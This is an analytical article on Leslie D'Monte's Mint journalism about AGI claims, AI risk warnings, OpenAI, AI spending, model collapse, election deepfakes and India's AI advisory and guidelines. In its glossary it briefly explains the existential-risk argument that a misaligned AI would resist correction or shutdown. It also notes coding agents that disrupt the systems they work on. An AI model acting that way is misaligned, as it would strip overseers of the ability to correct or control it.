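# Leslie D'Monte's Writing in Mint on AGI, AI Risk and India's AI Policy

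## D'Monte's career and his writing on AI up to 2023

Leslie D'Monte is an Indian journalist who covers technology and science. He has done much of his work on artificial intelligence for Mint, a business daily owned by HT Media. He has interviewed executives, written long features and short explainers, and discussed the week's technology news on Mint's podcast. He and the consultant Jayanth N. Kolla also wrote *AI Rising* (2023), a book about AI in India. His subjects include major disputes over whether machines are close to matching human intellect, how dangerous they could become, what governments should do about them, and whether India can build its own models.

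Identifying D'Monte's own views on these subjects takes some care, because a reporter mostly reports what other people think. A forecast in one of his interviews comes from the person he interviewed, and he wrote the book with a co-author.

### From the crime beat to AI

D'Monte started out as a crime reporter, filing his stories on a typewriter. He recalls those years in a farewell podcast episode, Mint Techcetra's *Three decades of tech journalism* (2025), along with his time at the computing titles Express Computer, Chip and ZDNet, when a first email address in India cost ₹15,000. He has also worked for Business Standard, the Indian Express and The Times of India. In 2010-11 he was a Knight Science Journalism Fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), on a programme that gives working reporters an academic year on campus. In the farewell episode he also describes walking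 into a basement laboratory in Boston to meet a scientist who was building a "robotic exoskeleton for human brains", which probably happened during that year. By 2023 the publisher of D'Monte and Kolla's book credited him with almost three decades as a reporter and editor.

Descriptions of D'Monte's job at Mint vary, mostly because he has held several. According to exchange4media's *Leslie D'Monte rejoins TechCircle as Executive Editor* (2021), he was Mint's Editor-South and National Technology Editor from November 2011 to December 2019. From November 2020, he spent most of a year as publishing director at Trivone Digital Services. In August 2021 he returned to HT Media as executive editor of TechCircle, where he worked with its technology and start-up teams and organised events. The podcast's standing description lists a later title, senior associate editor of Mint. MyPodcastData, a site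 that tracks podcast rankings, shows this undated description above episodes from May to July 2025. It is unclear when he took that post, but he probably still held it in his last months on the staff.

On 8 August 2025 the podcast announced that he was stepping down from both Mint and the show. But Play Podcasts' episode list, *Mint Techcetra*, shows him opening a new season on 21 November 2025 with Shouvik Das, a Mint technology journalist, and still hosting on 16 February 2026. Reletter's directory entry, *Mint Tech & AI*, lists him as one of three named writers of Mint's technology newsletter in early 2026. D'Monte's own short biography on Substack mentions the podcasts and the newsletter but gives no staff title. The safest description of him as of early 2026 is therefore a former senior associate editor of Mint who hosts its podcast and writes for its newsletter.

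### How much opinion each form allows

D'Monte's shortest pieces are question-and-answer explainers, in which he poses a handful of questions about a piece of news and answers each in a paragraph. They show which questions he thinks matter and which experts he trusts, but seldom much more about his own position. In a long feature he has room to contrast several people's views and choose whom to quote last, though he still expresses his own view mostly through theirs. In an interview he contributes only the questions, but he can build a premise into them and decide whether to press a weak answer.

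The newsletter is freer. Mint sends out two issues a week, Transformer on Mondays and Tech Talk on Fridays, and some headlines take a side, such as "India AI Summit: Ops need to match Optics" from February 2026. However, Reletter lists the issues without individual bylines, and D'Monte shares the newsletter with Das and another Mint journalist, Jas Bardia, so an unsigned issue may reflect his thinking or theirs.

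The podcast is the most informal of these outlets. Two or three hosts talk for about half an hour and air opinions that a news page would normally keep out. A June 2025 episode opens with the question of whether anyone is entitled to a job for life in the AI age, and D'Monte and Das then discuss whether technology companies are using AI as cover for layoffs. In January 2026 the two discussed the "Spicy Mode" of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, and whether the platform or the user should be responsible for obscene images. One of them argued that the matter was less about morality than about obeying local law. The episode notes on Play Podcasts don't attribute that remark to a particular host, nor do they attribute the December 2025 verdict that the year had not been about reaching human-level AI.

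Some episodes are not evidence of D'Monte's views. Mint made several with Dell Technologies, and others feature executives from IBM, the software firm Zafin and the chipmaker Micron. Colleagues named Karthik and Nelson John hosted those.

### Four terms

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. A chess program is not AGI, however well it plays, because it cannot also draft a contract or learn some biology. Some people define AGI as human-level performance at most paid work, others as the ability to learn an unfamiliar task as fast as a person would. Experts can therefore disagree about whether the same system is AGI.

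*Generative AI* produces text, images, sound, video or code in response to a request. Much earlier commercial AI instead sorted and scored things, for example by flagging a suspicious card payment.

A *large language model*, or LLM, is the kind of generative AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train it on vast amounts of text by having it repeatedly predict the next fragment of a passage and adjusting its internal numbers to make the right fragment more likely. To answer a question, the model produces one likely fragment, adds it to the text and predicts again. This basic loop doesn't check whether the result is true, which is one reason such models *hallucinate*, or present false statements as fact.

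*Existential risk* from AI is the risk that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The usual argument concerns a system that is more capable than people and has a goal its makers specified badly. Such a system would have a reason to stop people from correcting it or switching it off, and it might succeed. Some critics doubt that AI would pursue goals in this way. Others accept that it could happen one day but think the worry draws attention away from fraud, bias and lost jobs.

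### The interviews of 2016

Hardly any of this vocabulary appears in D'Monte's March 2016 email interview with Jack Hidary. Hidary, an entrepreneur and senior adviser at Google X Labs, which works on Google's speculative projects, or "moonshots", was about to speak at a technology conference in New Delhi. The full exchange survives in indiaesa.info's *Hidary, senior adviser at Google X Labs, on technology trends he sees*, a repost from Mint's website. The repost has no byline, but the author list of the news site DealStreetAsia links the interview to D'Monte.

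D'Monte asked Hidary seven questions, only one of them about AI. Noting that Hidary had earlier called for more Indian start-ups in AI and machine learning, he asked how the country should develop the skills. Hidary had already raised AI in answer to the first question, a general one about internet trends. He said the field was decades old, but faster computers, better algorithms and larger training datasets were now advancing it, and he expected it to reach manufacturing, cars and medicine.

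He went much further in his answer on skills. He expected AI systems for narrow jobs, such as monitoring a hospital patient or examining a retailer's transactions, but also systems with "more general purpose problem-solving capabilities" and AI that would help create the next generation of AI. Those last two forecasts have held up well. He also predicted that AI would diagnose a wide range of diseases and save thousands of lives by forecasting earthquakes.

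He warned that India had the talent but had not yet focused on AI "in a big way". To compete, it would have to train many more engineers and scientists, then back start-ups and incubators devoted to the field. He also raised his own question about what the country would do if automation put millions of manufacturing workers out of work. He proposed "an educational moonshot" but did not elaborate.

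D'Monte's next question was about Samba Energy, Hidary's company, and his last two were about Hidary's role in the Clinton Global Initiative and how Hidary found time for all his commitments. He did not ask what the educational moonshot would consist of, who would pay for it, or why Hidary thought earthquakes were predictable. He also did not comment on Hidary's claims that the number of internet users would grow from 3 billion to 6 billion within five years and that some new Android phones in India cost well under ₹1,000.

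D'Monte should also have asked about the commercial side. He asked whether India, "with almost 300 sunny days", was doing enough with solar power, which all but invites the answer no. Hidary called for much more solar power with battery storage. Two questions later, he said that Samba, which installs solar and battery systems, was entering the Indian market. D'Monte left readers to connect the two answers themselves.

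The format explains some of this. An interviewer who sends questions by email cannot easily interrupt, Mint ran edited excerpts, and a profile of a conference speaker rarely challenges its subject. Still, the piece is a poor guide to what D'Monte believed in 2016. It is better evidence of what he thought Mint's readers should hear about, especially skills and start-ups.

That year he also interviewed Ginni Rometty, then chief executive of IBM, which was selling its Watson system to businesses as "cognitive computing", its name for AI that helps people make decisions. The text of that interview is hard to find, and the nearest guide to her message for India is a speech she gave in Mumbai in February 2017 to Nasscom, the country's software industry association. According to Nasscom's account, she said that AI was now mainstream and was rapidly changing how people make decisions, and that India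 was digitising faster than other nations. She acknowledged that sceptics might see an age of layoffs and a widening gap between rich and poor, but she preferred to see an age of great hope.

Two years later Rometty's bet on Watson looked shaky. Fortune (2019) wrote, after talking to her, that "pretty much the entire world" believed IBM had overhyped it. "We never overpromised," she told the magazine, though she granted that the technology industry had learned it could not just put AI on top of existing ways of working. She also preferred to call Watson a "capability" rather than a business. Executives who made AI forecasts in 2016, in Mint or elsewhere, often had a product to sell, which is a reason to read their forecasts with caution.

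### *AI Rising*

The mood around AI had changed by the time D'Monte wrote about it at length in *AI Rising: India's Artificial Intelligence Growth Story*, published on 20 June 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT. D'Monte, a journalist, wrote the book with Kolla, who works for the industry as the founder of the research and consulting firm Convergence Catalyst and advises companies on new technologies. Only passages that the text marks as D'Monte's can be attributed to him alone.

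The publisher, Jaico, sells the 272-page paperback to students, investors, executives and policymakers. Its blurb promises enough information for readers to form their own opinion about AI. That is advertising, but readers describe the book similarly. The blog Me and My Bookshelf, in its review of *AI Rising* (2023), praises the authors for weighing pros and cons. One buyer quoted in Desertcart's shop listing for *AI Rising* likes the way they present uses of AI "with necessary checks and balances". The book seems to be more a primer than an argument for a thesis.

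The book has four parts, each with several chapters divided into short subsections. Every chapter begins with a quotation, and the references come at the end. According to Blogchatter's *Book Review*, D'Monte and Kolla cover the history of AI and its "godfathers", the laboratories and companies behind it, and what people use it for. They rely largely on case studies and anecdotes from fields including farming, healthcare, online shopping and crowd management. The same Desertcart buyer remarks that a reader can start on any page, which suits a reference book better than a sustained argument.

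On India, the book seems much more down to earth than Hidary's talk of moonshots. *Building AI the Indian Way* (2025), software developer Vishnu Dileesh's essay on the book, opens with a farmer in Andhra Pradesh who checks an AI forecast before sowing and a sanitation worker in Indore who is learning to operate a manhole-cleaning robot. Dileesh adds a small vendor who gets a loan because an algorithm has studied how the vendor pays bills, where a bank would have looked at a credit score. He sees the book as a snapshot of a country that builds its AI in "messy markets" and multilingual classrooms. A country can use AI widely in these ways without owning the underlying models. The book appeared nine months before the Indian government approved its IndiaAI Mission, a programme of public funding for computing power and home-grown models, which D'Monte later covered.

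D'Monte and Kolla also discuss jobs, security and personal data. The Me and My Bookshelf reviewer says that they address AI's potential effect on future job prospects, but gives no forecast or figure of theirs. It is even less clear whether the book covers machine self-awareness. Jaico, in its blurb, asks whether AI will take the reader's job "or even become self-aware", but the reviewer describes a discussion of scenarios in which AI surpasses human abilities, which it could do without being aware of anything. The discussion was thoughtful enough to leave the reviewer uneasy, but the reviewer does not say how likely D'Monte and Kolla thought such scenarios were.

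Readers broadly agreed that *AI Rising* (2023) was introductory but disagreed about whether that was a fault. The blog Book Food Language was the most enthusiastic, saying the authors had left "no stone unturned". Me and My Bookshelf gave the book four stars out of five and liked its plain language. On Desertcart, one buyer titled a warm review "A child's guide to AI" and recommended the book to schools, while another called it good for the layman and "not for the geeks". At least one early reader complained that it lacked detail on many of its topics.

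The complaint is plausible, because a book that runs from the history of AI to manhole robots in 272 pages cannot cover any topic in depth. The praise comes more from bloggers and shoppers than from specialists. The Me and My Bookshelf reviewer admits to knowing little about AI and thanks Jaico for the free copy. These readers can judge whether D'Monte and Kolla explain things clearly, and they say the two do, but only someone who already knows the technology can judge whether the book gets it right.

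## AGI claims, OpenAI and the dangers of AI, 2023 to 2026

Less than three weeks before *AI Rising* came out, D'Monte wrote a short explainer for Mint on why some of the people who built modern AI were warning against it. He was responding to several months of public alarm.

### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported that the signatories described an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators could reliably control. They wanted the laboratories to use the pause to agree on safety rules audited by outside experts, and governments to intervene if no pause came quickly.

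At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He and Yoshua Bengio did much of the early work on neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind today's AI. Bengio had already signed the pause letter, and on 30 May both men signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, also signed it.

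D'Monte (2023) published the explainer *Be afraid?* three days later. He starts by asking who is worried about AI. He first cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who is not sure humans can survive it, and then names Elon Musk, Bengio, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the American politician Andrew Yang among the thousands who wanted a pause. He finds it ironic that some of these experts had been "singing the praises of Generative AI" until a couple of months earlier. He then asks what they fear.

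The jibe fits some of them better than others. D'Monte says that Harari had been consistent. Marcus had spent years criticising large language models. Altman had plenty to gain from praising AI, but he had voiced his fear before OpenAI was founded. In a February 2015 blog post, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Hinton had changed his mind. He told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. GPT-4 had come out only that March, so a change of view within a few months is roughly what one would hope for from scientists who follow the evidence.

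Praising a technology is also largely consistent with fearing it. The capability that would make an AI system valuable, such as being able to design drugs without help, would also make it hard to stop if its goals were wrong. D'Monte could have made a stronger criticism by asking why the companies kept building the technology. He also writes that the experts of 30 May "reiterated their view", as though the same people had signed both documents. Altman signed the 30 May statement, which didn't commit him to anything specific, but he had not signed the earlier pause letter, which would have delayed OpenAI's work by six months.

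Many people in the field disagreed with the warnings, O'Brien (2023) noted for the Associated Press in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was among the sharpest critics. She was upset that Hinton had kept quiet during his decade at Google, even after the company pushed out Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of large language models. In remarks that Courthouse News carried, Mitchell said discrimination, hate speech and fake pornography were already hurting people, and that Hinton was "skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off."

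Hinton's defenders can answer that a harm now does not make a later one less likely, and that both stem from the same ignorance of how models work. Mint's *Policy need not wait for consensus on AGI* (2023), published that October, came close to this second point. It lists plagiarism, bias, lost jobs and privacy among the worries, and adds that researchers understand the arithmetic each artificial neuron performs but struggle to connect it with what the whole model does. This makes it hard to diagnose failures or certify that a model is safe. The subject is typical of D'Monte, but the article has no byline, so it is evidence only of what Mint was publishing.

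The pause never happened. Critics of the letter had objected that other countries would catch up, and the Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for that and that nobody "wins" by building an uncontrollable system. It also cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, before which scientists had halted some of their own experiments over safety fears. According to Shaastra, a magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others drafted another plan for delay in July 2026, which would postpone general superintelligence until 2040.

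Another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed the next month, and its signatories included engineers at the leading AI companies. An opinion writer in Deseret News (2026) supported the signatories but complained that no earlier appeal had "made the slightest difference". Insiders were still making such appeals in 2026, so the alarm that struck D'Monte as ironic in 2023 had lasted.

### Altman's dismissal and return

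On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, and within five days it reached a deal to bring him back. Gordon (2023) reported in Fortune that the new board would include the former US treasury secretary Lawrence Summers and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. No signed article by D'Monte on the crisis was found, which is surprising given his beat.

Mint's *Altman's ouster from OpenAI will revive the AI safety debate* (2023), which has no visible author, follows a Bloomberg report that arguments over safety had helped lead to Altman's removal. Three days later, Mint ran Parmy Olson's column *Altman's Return To OpenAI Is A Strategic Victory For Microsoft* (2023), in which she argued that Microsoft had come out with more control and less risk.

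The safety explanation had some support at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* quotes the board's complaint that Altman was "not consistently candid" with it, and a remark by Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, that removing Altman was needed to ensure that OpenAI built AGI "that benefits all of humanity". Some employees took Sutskever to mean that the company was moving too fast. But *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey's research for a book, emphasizes distrust. The directors had stopped believing Altman and could not persuade executives and staff that he should go. The two explanations overlap, because a board cannot oversee safety if it cannot trust what its chief executive tells it about safety. Still, the crisis is weak evidence that OpenAI had built anything dangerous.

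### The singularity and AGI

D'Monte returned to grand claims about AI in February 2025, after Musk wrote that we are "on the event horizon of the singularity". In *Is AI on the cusp of a singularity?*, D'Monte (2025) first explains that an event horizon is the outer edge of a black hole, from which not even light can escape. He then says that the AI singularity is when AI surpasses human intelligence and sets off rapid, unpredictable technological growth, and that "it's known as artificial general intelligence or AGI".

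Most people who use both terms take AGI to mean a level of ability and the singularity to mean something that might happen after AI reaches that level. For the singularity to follow, AI systems would have to become good at AI research, the systems they designed would have to be even better at it, and the cycle would have to continue without running short of chips, electricity, time for experiments or good ideas. A person can believe the first of these steps will happen and doubt any of the others.

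Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who did most to popularise the idea of the singularity, expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Under D'Monte's definition, these are the same event. Kurzweil thinks that by 2045 people will have merged with their machines and multiplied their intelligence enormously. He gave both dates in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and kept them in a 2024 sequel.

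Treating AGI and runaway progress as the same thing makes the question in D'Monte's headline almost impossible to answer. A model that passes law exams and writes good software is evidence that AGI is closer, but it is little evidence of whether progress will accelerate beyond our control. A sceptic who shows that power supplies will limit runaway growth has not shown that human-level AI is far off.

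Musk's own point also gets lost. A traveller falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon first, and after that can no longer avoid the singularity at the centre. So if Musk chose the image with care, he meant that we can barely turn back now, not that superhuman AI is here. D'Monte's account of the physics gave him enough to ask why turning back should be impossible, especially since Musk had signed a letter two years earlier asking the industry to stop.

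D'Monte's shorthand merges AGI with the singularity, but a definition shouldn't assume that one would quickly follow the other, because that is the main thing in dispute. The shorthand does have a decent defence. Some researchers expect the gap to be very short, because a company with one AI system as good as its best researcher could run thousands of copies day and night. If they are right, merging the two does little harm.

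The best measurements since then come from METR, an American research organisation that tests AI systems. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model can complete it half the time. In March 2025, a month after D'Monte's explainer, the longest time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is nearly five doublings in twenty months, although the tasks were not the same throughout.

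Musk's excitement about human-level ability therefore looks much more reasonable than it did in February 2025, at least for software. The case for a singularity is less clear. METR puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. Growth at that rate is extremely fast but foreseeable. If it continued, models would handle tasks of a working month (about 160 hours) in roughly nine months. A doubling time that kept shrinking because AI was improving AI would suggest a singularity. The doubling time has shrunk from about seven months in METR's 2025 estimate, but developers have also been spending far more on chips and staff, and it is impossible to separate the two causes from the trend alone.

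### AI spending and its returns

By the end of 2025, investors had put so much money into AI that Mint questioned whether they would get it back. *Tech Talk* (2025), the last round-up of the year from Mint's newsletter, was headlined "Massive bets, Murky returns". The writer signs off in the first person but gives no name, so it is unclear whether D'Monte wrote it.

Companies were betting huge sums on AI. The research firm Gartner expected AI spending to approach $1.5 trillion in 2025. In late October, Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, had become the first company worth $5 trillion, though its value had slipped to about $4.6 trillion by the time of the newsletter. OpenAI and the software company Oracle were planning five large data centres under their $500 billion Stargate project.

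D'Monte's newsletter treats two findings on the returns from AI as contradictory. In a Wharton study, 75% of large American firms reported a return on their AI investment. A study from MIT found that 95% of organisations had seen no measurable return, despite spending $30-40 billion on generative AI. But the studies partly measure different things. A manager who sees staff writing reports faster may tell a survey that AI is paying off, even if the company's accounts show no return because it hasn't cut costs or sold more. The MIT study makes much the same point, that individuals gain but the gains don't appear on balance sheets.

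Another of the sceptical figures was Gartner's forecast that companies would abandon 30% of generative AI projects after a trial by the end of 2025. The writer, publishing in the last days of December, should have asked whether it had come true. The newsletter also gets demand wrong, giving ChatGPT "more than a million" users. Altman had claimed over 800 million a week that October, as Tech.eu (October 2025) reported in *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. The mistake would have badly misled a reader trying to judge whether the spending made sense.

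The newsletter is better on what critics call circular investment. Nvidia had agreed to take a stake in OpenAI, reportedly worth up to $100 billion, while the two developed data centres full of Nvidia chips. Some of Nvidia's money would therefore come back to it as sales, which could make demand look stronger than it was. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied that there was a bubble, arguing that people were using and paying for the models.

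The article ends with researchers at JP Morgan, who make a better case than Huang. They say that only about 7% of the world's fibre-optic network was in use at the peak of the dot-com boom, whereas data centres now run at close to 80%, with very few standing empty. They add that today's big spenders have much more capital behind them. This is a good reply to the worry that companies are building for customers who don't exist, but a weaker one to the worry about returns, because a busy chip can still lose money for whoever rents it. The researchers, whose bank sells the "active management" they recommend, admit that assumptions about returns, including how long the equipment will last, remain open.

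### Can AI agents do the work?

The same issue describes AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions for a user, as "nudging AI closer" to AGI. That is a significant concession, given the newsletter's sceptical headline. Mint's podcast concluded the same month that 2025 had not been about reaching human-level AI. The two views are compatible, because a field can move towards a goal without mainly pursuing it.

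Mint was much more doubtful about agents that write software. The writer warned that they hallucinate, miss basic errors and sometimes disrupt the systems they are meant to improve, and that "fully autonomous developers cannot yet be trusted". The main evidence was a randomised trial by METR, which found that developers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them. The writer concluded from this that AI "can slow teams down".

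The trial was a good one, but by December it was weak evidence. METR ran it in early 2025 with just 16 experienced programmers, who worked on open-source projects they already knew well. It is hard for an AI assistant to be useful in those conditions, because the programmer starts with so much knowledge that the AI lacks. A defender of the tools could fairly reply that the result showed little about how they would help a newcomer to a project, or about the better models released since.

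That reply turned out to be right. By November 2026 METR was reporting that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. The newsletter's 19% was a poor guide to the following year.

The warning about trust has held up better. METR's time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, and no company would let a programmer with that success rate work unsupervised on its payment system. As models take on longer tasks, people also have more work to check. The newsletter's advice to keep human judgement in the process still makes sense, even though the study behind it is out of date.

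### How falsehoods get into training data

D'Monte returned to hallucination in January 2026, in an issue about what happens when models train on one another's mistakes. Kumari (2026) reposted the opening on the trade site TelecomLive under the title *What should we do when AI starts believing its own fiction?* D'Monte argues that even experts can fall for AI-written errors outside their own specialism. The deeper problem, in this account, is that developers train models on web pages, books, research papers and code that already include AI-written material.

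Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong founding date for a small company. The error could reach another model like this:

1. A blogger asks the chatbot for a profile of the company and publishes the answer without checking it. Nothing on the page shows that a machine wrote it.
2. Other writers, or other chatbots with access to web search, repeat the date in their own words. It now appears on several pages that look independent.
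3. A developer collects those pages for a new model's training data. Its filters throw out spam, gibberish and exact copies, but a fluent, reworded falsehood looks like any other text.
4. During training, the developer adjusts the new model to make the text it has collected more likely, including the wrong date. The more often the date appears, the stronger the effect tends to be.
5. The new model gives the date to its own users, some of whom publish it.

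The newsletter's headline is a little misleading, because a model doesn't have to believe anything for this to happen, and people do much of the copying.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme version of this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained a second on the first one's output, and repeated the process. After several generations, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. Rare material disappears first because each model overproduces what is common in its data, so the next is trained on even less of the rest.

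Developers have a good answer to the extreme version, which is that they can keep the human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models did not collapse when researchers added machine-written text to the original data instead of replacing it. Companies also train on AI output deliberately and successfully, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each answer before it goes into the data. But neither practice would remove the wrong founding date. Keeping the old text preserves variety but doesn't correct errors, and no program can check most historical or biographical claims the way it can test code.

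Agents could make the problem worse, because they read and write web pages at a speed people can't match. In another issue from early 2026, which Reletter lists as "Human Web to Agentic Internet: Six ways AI is rewriting online rules", the writer says that until a year earlier people had typically shaped the internet by searching, writing blogs, editing Wikipedia, arguing on forums and linking to one another. This is rather nostalgic, since search rankings and social media algorithms had determined much of what people saw for well over a decade. Agents add the ability to act online. The December issue had already mentioned systems that make payments for users in the United States, and new browsers with AI built in, such as Perplexity's Comet.

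### Huang's claim that AGI has arrived

In March 2026 Huang went further than denying a bubble and said that AGI had been achieved. D'Monte does not appear to have responded, and the latest signed piece by him on AGI that is easy to find is the February 2025 explainer. Huang's claim needed the kind of short, sceptical explainer that D'Monte writes, because Huang sells the chips that most AI companies depend on and whether the claim is true depends heavily on how AGI is defined.

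METR's results from later that year strongly support Huang's claim if AGI means matching skilled people at many software tasks. But the tests were made up largely of software tasks, so they cannot settle the claim if AGI means matching people across most intellectual work. A reader who had learned the term from D'Monte's explainer would have thought Huang was announcing the singularity.

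## AI rules, deepfakes and international summits, 2023 to 2026

By the time Huang announced that AGI had arrived, governments had been arguing for more than two years about how to regulate AI. D'Monte lists digital policy among his subjects on Substack, but signed articles by him on the main foreign rules, the Indian government's first AI advisory or deepfakes in the 2024 election are hard to find. The best evidence of his views on regulation is Mint's podcast from 2025 and 2026, which he hosts with Das. Mint's other coverage shows what its readers were learning in the meantime, but not what he thought about it.

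### Foreign rules and the Bletchley summit

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024), in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, explain that it required large AI developers to share their safety tests with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and soon signed another directing officials to remove barriers to AI development.

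The European Union took the opposite approach. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and puts heavy duties on others, such as software that screens job applicants. The law firm White & Case calls it the first comprehensive framework of its kind. Mint ran an article by the news agency AFP comparing the two approaches, *How the World Is Regulating AI as It Grows Bigger* (2025). It called the United States a relative "Wild West" and the European rules highly complex.

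Two days after Biden signed his order, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including India, the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

Das, not D'Monte, reported on the summit for Mint. In *Don't demonize AI, says minister after UK summit*, Das (2023) wrote that India would build on the declaration at its own summit the next month. The minister in the headline was Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then India's junior minister for information technology. His plea was slightly at odds with the warning India had just signed. Four months later, his ministry made a demand of AI companies far stricter than anything agreed at Bletchley.

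### The advisory of March 2024

In late February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot gave an unflattering answer when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Chandrasekhar said publicly that the answer broke Indian law. On 1 March the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent an advisory to online platforms. Sinha (2024) reported in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* that platforms would now need the government's "explicit permission" before offering any "unreliable" AI model to "users on the Indian Internet".

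MeitY also told platforms to:

- prevent their AI systems from showing bias or discrimination, or threatening the integrity of elections
- warn users, for example in a pop-up, that the output of an untested model might be wrong
- put a label or hidden identifying data on synthetic material that could serve as a deepfake, meaning a realistic image, recording or video of something that did not happen
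- report back within 15 days on what they had done.

The permission requirement was the worst part. All large language models hallucinate, which makes them unreliable, so on a literal reading the government had claimed a veto over every chatbot in the country. MeitY didn't say how companies should apply for permission or what standard they had to meet. *India's foray into regulating AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that MeitY hadn't defined "untested", "significant" or "Indian Internet" either.

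Start-ups were scathing about the advisory and foreign technology firms took offence, according to *India's Nimble AI Approach*, a brief from the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore. Aravind Srinivas, the Indian-born chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a bad move by India. On 4 March Chandrasekhar said that only large platforms would need permission and start-ups would not, as ANI reported in *Advisory on need for permission for AI deployment not applicable to startups* (2024). But the exemption wasn't in the advisory, and a start-up that reached its customers through a large company's model would still have had to wait for that company to get permission. The timing was also odd, because on 7 March the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, which would pay Indian companies to build new models.

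On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory. The ministry dropped the permission requirement and the status report but still wanted platforms to comply immediately, according to Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout*. It kept the provisions on bias and elections, the warnings about unreliable output and the labels for possible deepfakes. It also asked that the hidden data identify any user who altered such material.

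ISAS (2024) interpreted the new version as a turn to self-regulation, with the government trusting companies to balance innovation against risk. That is true of the decision to release a model, which went back to the company, but less accurate after release, because MeitY still expected platforms to label deepfakes and make them traceable. Two years later, MeitY made labelling a binding rule.

It is unclear whether D'Monte took a side in March 2024, but his later podcasts suggest that he would have disliked the permission requirement. In November 2025 he and Das discussed India's approach to AI governance as an attempt to guide innovation "without strangling it", in the words of the episode notes on Play Podcasts, and a licence for every chatbot would conflict with that aim.

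### Deepfakes in the 2024 election

Mint published *Let us spread the word*, an unsigned article about deepfakes, in November 2023, months before India voted between April and June 2024. It described a viral clip that had harmed the actor Rashmika Mandanna by putting her face on another woman's body. The writer predicted that such fakes would also harm the election, and urged campaigners to warn voters about them because restraints on AI would take time.

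The forecast was mostly wrong about the form the fakes would take. Two days before the last day of voting, Rebelo (2024) reported in *Deepfakes Underwhelm As Political Parties Rely On Cheap AI Voice Clones* that parties were using AI mainly to clone politicians' voices cheaply. A campaign records a local politician, trains software to imitate the voice, and has a computer phone voters with a personal message. The calls cost an eighth as much as calls from a human call centre, and parties made more than 50 million of them in the two months before voting began, according to GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology.

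Even if no one was called twice, the fifty million calls reached only about 5% of India's roughly 968 million registered voters. The politicians had also generally agreed to have their voices copied. A voter who thinks the local candidate has phoned in person has been misled, but much less seriously than one who hears a candidate confess to a crime that never took place.

Parties also made fakes of their opponents. GNET describes a video from the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party in which a jailed rival appears to play the guitar and sing a Bollywood song. The opposition Congress party changed the lyrics of another song to accuse Modi of handing the country to big business. These are closer to satire than to forgery, since hardly anyone would believe that the jailed politician had really performed the song.

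Pamposh Raina runs the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which was set up in March 2024 and invites the public to send it suspicious recordings over WhatsApp. These recordings gave Raina a good view of what voters were seeing. *Year of elections* (Raina, 2024) draws lessons from the hundreds of files the unit reviewed, mainly that AI audio was more common than deepfake video. ThePrint based its headline on that lesson when it reprinted the article as *There were fewer deepfakes during the Lok Sabha elections*.

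This is only partly reassuring, because the unit could examine only what people found suspicious enough to send. It would never have seen a convincing fake that circulated in a private family group. Audio is particularly hard to judge because listeners have no odd hands or badly synchronised lips to notice. The evidence is good enough to show that deepfakes didn't swamp the election, but not to show how many votes they changed.

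When D'Monte and Das discussed fakes on the podcast in 2025, they were more concerned with fraud and forgery, which are more ordinary and much better documented dangers than a stolen election. In July an episode covered "digital arrests", a fraud in which callers posing as police frighten victims into handing over their savings. In November the hosts praised Google's Nano Banana image generator for its speed and accuracy but worried that people would use it to forge identity documents.

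### Who is responsible?

Several episodes of the podcast in 2025 dealt with who should be responsible for what an AI system does. A June episode about Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate human intimacy, covered whether the law should treat a chatbot as a product or a service. The distinction matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable for the harm it causes even if the maker was not careless. In July, after Altman said that people trusted ChatGPT too much, the podcast discussed whether users, platforms or "the regulators who still haven't shown up" should decide how much trust is too much.

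That last phrase suggests impatience with the government, but by the end of the year the podcast's tone was more sympathetic. MeitY's AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, set out principles and relied on existing laws instead of a new AI act. In their December review of the year, D'Monte and Das said AI had become "a governance story" and presented India's preference for labels, competition oversight and existing laws over heavy regulation as sensible.

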